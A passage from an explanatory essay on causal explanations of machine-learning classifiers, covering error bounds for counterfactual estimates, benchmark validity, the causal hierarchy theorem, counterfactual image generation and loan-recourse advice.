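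Real rewrites can fall well short of the condition in the first result. On the disease posts, Gemini's rewrites ordered only 48% of symptom pairs correctly by average importance. *TimeSAE* (Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem that allows for some error. It explains classifiers and forecasters of time series, such as heart recordings and electricity data, using a sparse autoencoder, which encodes each series with a long list of learned concepts, only a few of them active at once. Changing one concept and decoding the result gives an approximate counterfactual.

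Let δ(I) be the true average effect of an intervention I, and d(I) the estimate. The estimate has two sources of error. The black box may respond differently to the original series and its reconstruction, by ε_rec on average, and differently to the true and the decoded counterfactual, by ε_cf. Therefore

|d(I) − δ(I)| ≤ ε_cf + ε_rec

Suppose the first of two interventions has the larger true effect, by a gap Δ. In the worst case, the first estimate is too low by the full error and the second too high by the same amount. So

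d(I₁) − d(I₂) ≥ Δ − 2(ε_cf + ε_rec)

Two estimated effects are sure to keep their true order if the total error in each, ε_cf + ε_rec, is less than Δ/2, where Δ is the difference between the true effects. For true effects of 0.50 and 0.30, the total error must stay below 0.10. An error of 0.12 in each could produce estimates of 0.38 and 0.42, which reverses the order.

Oublal and colleagues tested this with 200 interventions on artificial series, in which the shape and spacing of spikes determine the class. The total error was 0.066, below the reported half-gap of 0.142, and the rank correlation between true and estimated effects was 0.94. However, 200 interventions form 19,900 pairs, each with its own gap. If the error had been below half the gap for every pair, the rank correlation would have been exactly 1. The theorem therefore guarantees the correct order for concepts whose effects differ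 greatly, but concepts with similar effects may still be ranked in the wrong order.

Checking the condition also requires the true effects, which researchers rarely have. *TimeSAE* gives no half-gap for series from a new source because their true effects are unavailable. Yet it reports rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88 between true and estimated effects for such series, so it is unclear what the estimates were compared with.

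### How much depends on the generating process?

Toker and colleagues argue that their causal graphs need not match the real world, because a faithful explanation describes whatever the classifier has learned. They are right about the measurement, since the difference between the classifier's outputs for any two texts is exact. But the reference effects are total effects, so, as with age and grey hair, they depend on the causal graph as well as the classifier. Without the arrow from gender to education, the applicant in the earlier example would keep her bachelor's degree when her gender changed. The scores therefore partly measure how well a method reproduces the designers' assumptions about applicants.

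The reference effects also depend on how GPT-4o writes. A temperature of zero makes its output repeatable, but a small change in the instructions can still alter many sentences. In one published pair, the only intended change is to the applicant's socioeconomic status, from low to medium, but the new statement also adds claims about leading teams and increasing client engagement. A classifier that did not use social background could still score the second statement higher because of these achievements, and the benchmark would record the difference as an effect of socioeconomic status. Such rewording may also help explain why Gemini's small edits scored badly on the disease posts.

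Thirteen people checked samples of the texts and found them fluent. They rated the pairs 4.44 out of 5 for how plausibly the second text was a counterfactual version of the first. They could find or infer 98% of the intended concept values in the interviews and all of them in the disease posts, but only 85% in the job applications. When GPT-4o leaves a concept out of a text, an intervention on that concept may not change the classifier's input.

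CEBaB and LIBERTy therefore measure different effects. CEBaB's human edits show how a classifier responds when a review describes better service and otherwise stays much the same, while LIBERTy's regenerated texts show how it responds to a document that the whole causal model, including GPT-4o, would have produced. Rewriting was more accurate than matching on CEBaB but less accurate on LIBERTy, so a method's score on one benchmark is a poor guide to its score on the other.

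## What can Pearl's theory guarantee about a trained model?

Neither text benchmark covers the particular classifier an auditor has to examine, but a mathematical guarantee would apply to every classifier that meets its conditions. Pearl's theory, together with ordinary statistics, guarantees a lot about what a classifier does with given inputs, but much less about what those inputs would have looked like under different circumstances.

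### Exact answers and sampling error

Suppose an experimenter runs a classifier f with fixed parameters on two complete images, x and x′. The difference f(x′) − f(x) is the exact effect of replacing x with x′. Confounding is impossible because the experimenter chose both inputs and nothing else affects the output.

An average effect has to come from a sample. Let each pair consist of an image with a concept and the same image without it, and suppose that the pairs are independent draws from the population of interest. If the classifier's scores lie between 0 and 1, each difference lies between −1 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of bounded quantities, then gives for n pairs

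P(|estimate − true average| ≥ ε) ≤ 2 exp(−nε²/2)

Setting the right-hand side equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = 2 ln(2/δ) / ε²

Keeping the error below 0.05 with 95% confidence (ε = δ = 0.05) requires about 2,950 pairs. This number doesn't depend on the number of pixels or parameters, so a huge network needs no more pairs than a small one. Raising the confidence to 99% increases the requirement only to about 4,200 pairs, but keeping the error below 0.01 at 95% confidence takes about 74,000. An auditor who tests 100 concepts can divide δ by 100 and use about 6,600 pairs per concept to keep all 100 estimates within 0.05 of the truth, with 95% confidence overall.

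Sampling cannot prove that a concept never matters. If the output stays the same in all 2,950 pairs, the auditor can conclude only, with 95% confidence, that the concept changes the output in fewer than about 0.1% of cases. A classifier that used the concept in one picture in 10,000 would pass this test about three times in four.

### Errors that more pairs cannot remove

These figures depend on each pair being correct, meaning that x′ shows the same scene without the car. If a generator draws the pictures, its mistakes add a second source of error.

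One way to measure those mistakes is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of images. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if some test could always distinguish their images. Let P₁ and P₀ be the true distributions of images under do(C = 1) and do(C = 0), and let Q₁ and Q₀ be the generator's versions.

The average of a score between 0 and 1 equals the probability that the score exceeds t, averaged over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Replacing P₁ with Q₁ changes each of these probabilities by at most the distance between P₁ and Q₁, so it changes the average score by no more than that. The same applies to P₀ and Q₀. With an unlimited number of generated pairs, therefore,

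|estimated effect − true effect| ≤ TV(P₁, Q₁) + TV(P₀, Q₀)

If both distances are 0.1, the estimate can be wrong by 0.2. For example, suppose a classifier ignores cars and labels half of all street scenes "bicycle". When the generator adds a car, it also smears one scene in ten, which makes the classifier label an empty road "bicycle". When it removes a car, it smears one scene in ten so that a bicycle loses the label. The estimated effect of cars is then 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, although the true effect is 0. Using more pairs would make the estimate more precise but would not remove this error.

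This bound is hard to use in practice. Measuring the distances requires images from the true distributions under intervention, and researchers use a generator because they don't have those images. The distance also reaches its maximum of 1 if a generator slightly blurs every picture, because a test for blur can always identify the generated pictures. The bound is then uninformative, even if the classifier hardly reacts to blur. A measure that treated small pixel changes as small errors would penalise the blur less. But a bound based on that measure would need a limit on how quickly the classifier's score can change, and adversarial patterns can change the score a great deal while barely changing the pixels.

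### The causal hierarchy theorem

More data about the world would not generally solve the problem either. The causal hierarchy has three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactual. In the causal hierarchy theorem, Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost every structural causal model with finitely many variables and values, some other model gives the same answers on one rung but a different answer to at least one question on the next.

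"Almost every" means that a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has probability 0 of being an exception. The exceptions are a few models in which experiments settle every counterfactual. Associations alone do not determine the effects of every intervention in any model.

Bareinboim and colleagues illustrate the gap between experiments and counterfactuals with a drug trial. One coin toss decides whether a patient gets the drug, and a second coin, U, affects recovery. In one model, patients recover if U is heads and die if it is tails, whether or not they take the drug. In another, treated patients recover if U is heads, and untreated patients recover if it is tails. In both models, half of the treated and half of the untreated patients recover, so no trial could distinguish the models. But a patient who took the drug and died would have died anyway under the first model, and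 would certainly have lived without the drug under the second.

The theorem means that causal inference requires some assumption from outside the data. Bareinboim and colleagues emphasise that such inference is still possible. A causal diagram can supply what the data lack, as it does in backdoor adjustment.

For an image classifier, this limit applies to the process that produces the images. Even a million labelled portraits do not alone determine how hair would change if people aged. An experiment that aged people at random would still not generally show how one particular person would have looked at a different age.

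The classifier itself is one of the exceptions, because it always gives the same output for the same input. In the simplest exception that Bareinboim and colleagues give, X is a coin toss and Y copies X. Any model that matches the experiments must also make Y copy X, so it gives the same counterfactuals. In *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference*, Ibeling and Icard (2021) state the general rule that if a model is fully deterministic, each experiment has only one possible result, and the experiments together settle every counterfactual. One can therefore find out what the classifier would have output for x′ by running it on x′.

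Pearl's theory guarantees that an experimenter can answer any particular question about a specified input, but nobody can run the model on every possible input to get all the answers. Black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels already allow 2⁷⁸⁴ different inputs.

A program that makes random choices does not have this guarantee. Suppose a language model approves half of all loan applications at random, whatever the form says. It refuses one applicant, who asks whether a higher income would have changed the decision. As with the dead patient, repeated trials are consistent with both answers. The bank can find the exact answer if it recorded the random seed, the number from which the program derives its random choices. The seed is then another input, so the bank can run the program again with the same seed and a higher income.

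### One photograph, several counterfactuals

A counterfactual output is therefore exact once someone supplies the counterfactual input, but obtaining that input remains difficult. Pan and Bareinboim (2024) prove in *Counterfactual Image Editing* that images and their labels almost never determine what the images would have looked like under an intervention. They also prove that adding the correct causal diagram is not enough, as the earlier calculation with age and grey hair illustrated.

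In their example, 40% of old people and 20% of young people have grey hair. Several models match these data perfectly but give different probabilities that a young man without grey hair would have had it if he had been old. The last column of the table applies these probabilities to the earlier classifier, which looks only at hair and gives a score for "old" of 0.9 to grey hair and 0.2 to any other colour.

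| Assumption | Chance of grey hair if he were old | His expected score |
|---|---|---|
| Ageing does not affect hair; a hidden factor influences both | 0 | 0.20 |
| Anyone grey when young would also be grey when old | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Hair colour when old is unrelated to hair colour when young | 0.40 | 0.48 |

A causal diagram with an arrow from age to hair and no hidden common cause rules out the first row. It allows the other two rows, and any chance from 0.25 to 0.5. The upper end corresponds to the odd assumption that nobody who is grey when young would be grey when old. The classifier is the same in every row, and its scores for the two possible portraits are known exactly.

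Unlabelled features cause a further problem. Suppose half of the people in each age group are smiling. The data then fit two models equally well: one in which ageing never changes whether a person smiles, and one in which it always does. Anyone would reject the second model, but only because of what they already know about people.

Pan and Bareinboim respond by seeking a weaker guarantee. The user lists the features that matter, and the generator must keep their counterfactual probabilities within the range that the data and the diagram allow. Generators that made the young man's hair grey with probability 0.3 or 0.45 would both pass. This requirement prevents clear mistakes, such as changing the man's sex when only his age should change, but it still allows a range of answers.

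To get a single answer, one needs stronger assumptions. De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, treat an image as the result of known causes, such as age, and random noise u. They assume that no hidden factor links the noise to the causes, that the probability densities are well behaved, and that the process g is monotone:

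(g(u₁) − g(u₂)) · (u₁ − u₂) ≥ 0 for any two values of the noise, with the causes held fixed

For a single number, this means that an intervention preserves rank. If a group of people all switched to a thicker pen, the person with the third-thinnest stroke would still have the third-thinnest. For whole images, the method uses the mapping from noise to images that minimizes the squared distance moved. This mapping is unique once the noise distribution is chosen. Requiring only that the mapping be reversible would not make it unique, because the noise can be rotated in the same way as latent factors. The paper concludes that earlier image generators without such a result, including De Sousa Ribeiro's own 2023 method, cannot support causal claims.

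Real photographs may not meet these conditions. *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) describes the conditions for identification in high dimensions as demanding in practice. *Causal-Adapter* (2025) adapts an existing text-to-image diffusion model to make counterfactual pictures. It reports that its edits can be reversed well, but that good recovery is not a formal guarantee.

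Rank preservation is also an assumption about people, so a better generator could not establish it. In the example of the young man, it corresponds to the second row of the table, where nobody loses grey hair by ageing. Ibeling and Icard prove that no experiment can confirm an assumption this strong. Their theorem covers discrete variables and any assumption that would let a researcher derive all counterfactuals from observations and experiments, and it holds even if every possible experiment could be repeated without limit. The case for rank preservation has to rest on other knowledge, such as the biology of hair.

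### Redundant causes

Even when every experiment is possible, several explanations can fit the results. Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the quantity they want to know, the interventions they used, and the equivalence class, the set of explanations they cannot tell apart with their evidence.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a very small example. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and a standard analysis found brain activity related to the people's emotions. The example is a network with one input X, which is 0 or 1, and two internal nodes that both copy it:

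- A = X
- B = X
- Y = 1 if A or B is 1, otherwise 0

An explanation names the nodes that matter. To test it, the experimenter sets all the other nodes to 0 and checks whether the output is still correct. An explanation that names only A, only B, or both passes, because Y still equals X if at least one of the two nodes is left unchanged. Only an explanation that names neither fails.

Preferring the shortest explanation doesn't decide between A and B, and no other reasonable preference can, because swapping the two nodes leaves the network unchanged. At this stage, the correct report is that either node is enough.

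If the experimenter forces A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1. This refutes the explanation that names only B, under which the output would be 0. Forcing B to 1 likewise refutes the explanation that names only A, so only the explanation that names both is left. In general, adding interventions can remove explanations from the set that fits perfectly but can never add any. It is hard to know which interventions to try, because a large network may have backup routes that operate only for some inputs.

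The same thing can happen with concepts in photographs. Suppose a classifier outputs "bus" if it detects wheels or windows. Half of its test images show a bus with both, and the rest have neither. Erasing only the wheels or only the windows from a bus picture doesn't change the output, so a method that only removes one object at a time would assign no effect to either. But adding wheels to a picture without a bus always changes the output. The causal concept effect of wheels covers both kinds of picture. The classifier outputs "bus" for all of them when wheels are present and for half when wheels are absent, so the effect is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5.

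Someone with black-box access can only set X and read Y, and would see that Y equals X whether the network used only A, only B or both. An explanation based on inputs and outputs can therefore correctly identify what changes the output, but not how the network produces that change.

### Matching the claim to the evidence

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers about the internal workings of models. They compared the rung of the causal ladder that each method could support with the rung that the wording suggested. Readers could take roughly half of the claims to mean something stronger than the evidence supported. In a typical case, researchers found that changing a component altered the model's behaviour, then called the component "the" circuit for that behaviour. The count depends on how one interprets verbs such as "encodes". Joshi and colleagues attribute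 the mismatch to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings.

They point out that such an experiment shows at most that changing the component is sufficient to change the output. It does not show that the component is necessary or that no other component could do the same. In the two-node network, forcing A to 1 is sufficient to make the output 1, but A is not necessary when B is on.

A counterfactual claim about a deterministic network can be tested if it specifies the input, the component and the value that replaces it. For example, an experimenter can run the same input again with the component switched off and see whether the output changes. Joshi and colleagues, who put necessity on the counterfactual rung, are therefore too pessimistic about such networks when they describe counterfactual claims as largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. This test cannot show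 that the component represents a concept such as honesty, or that the result holds for other inputs.

Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can show that evidence about what the network learned is weaker than it seems. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test in which simple classifiers predicted the sentiment of film reviews from the activations of the language model BERT. At every layer, they did much better than chance but not significantly better than classifiers that used copies of BERT with random weights. Their success therefore could not show that BERT had learned to compute sentiment.

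### Advice to a rejected applicant

An explanation can describe a program correctly and still be bad advice. Beckers (2022), in *Causal Explanations and XAI*, imagines a bank that grants a loan when

income + 5 × savings > 225,000

Savings equal 30% of income plus an initial deposit. People with savings above 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box at the bank. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, and a program trained on past applications might learn to approve anyone who has one. Beckers calls it absurd to advise an applicant to rent a box.

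The advice is useless if the program only predicts what the bank will decide by its own rule. If the program makes the decision, renting a box would work, at least until the bank retrained the program. But it would not improve the applicant's ability to repay, so a box can be a cause of the prediction without being a cause of the outcome.

Recourse is advice to people about what they could do to change a decision that went against them. Suppose a loan applicant has an income of 75,000 and an initial deposit of 2,500, and therefore savings of 25,000. The applicant's total under the bank's rule is 200,000, so the bank refuses the loan. The table shows what happens if the applicant earns more.

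| Change | Income | Savings | Total | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | Refused |
| Higher income, savings unchanged | 86,000 | 25,000 | 211,000 | Refused |
| Higher income, savings grow with it | 86,000 | 28,300 | 227,500 | Approved |
| Much higher income, savings unchanged | 101,000 | 25,000 | 226,000 | Approved |

Changing only the income on the form shows that the applicant needs more than 100,000, which is exactly true of the bank's decision rule. But in this example a higher income also raises savings, so an income just above 85,000 would be enough. To find this lower figure, the adviser needs a causal model of the applicant's finances as well as the bank's rule. The adviser also has to mention the savings, because an applicant who heard only "earn 86,000" might spend the extra money and be refused again.

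Beckers distinguishes three kinds of explanation, each useful for a different decision.

A sufficient explanation gives values that guarantee the output. It should also state which other variables must not be changed by intervention for the guarantee to hold. For example, an income of 50,000 and an initial deposit of 25,000 lead to savings of 40,000 and a total of 250,000. That income and deposit are enough for a loan if the applicant doesn't touch the savings. If the applicant spends 20,000 of the savings, the total falls to 150,000 and the bank refuses the loan.

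A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the output. It must specify what stays fixed and what may change in response. For the rejected applicant, the explanation might be that an income of 86,000 instead of 75,000 would have brought approval if the initial deposit had stayed the same and savings had grown with income in the usual way.

An actual cause is part of a minimal set of facts that guaranteed the output, where some other values of those facts would not have guaranteed it. Suppose an applicant with an income of 250,000 and savings of 125,000 is given a loan. The savings were enough by themselves, so changing the income would not have led to a refusal, and there is no counterfactual explanation in terms of income. But an income of 250,000 guarantees the loan whatever happens to the savings, and an income of 200,000 does not, so the income is an actual cause.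 This is useful to an applicant who is thinking of taking a job that pays 200,000 and spending the savings.

Beckers proves that if no input causes another, the various definitions of sufficiency are equivalent, and so are those of counterfactual dependence. Beckers considers this a serious limitation of methods that assume independence, and I agree where those methods give advice. But changing one entry on a form doesn't change the others, so someone who only wants to know how the bank's program responds to the form can ignore the distinctions and needs no causal model of the world.

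Advice does need a causal model, and Beckers assumes a complete and deterministic one, which a real bank would not have. A bank without such a model can still give advice that is certain to work as long as its rule stays the same. The rule alone guarantees approval to anyone with savings of 45,001, whatever their income. But the applicant would have to save another 20,001, when a pay rise of just over 10,000 might have been enough.
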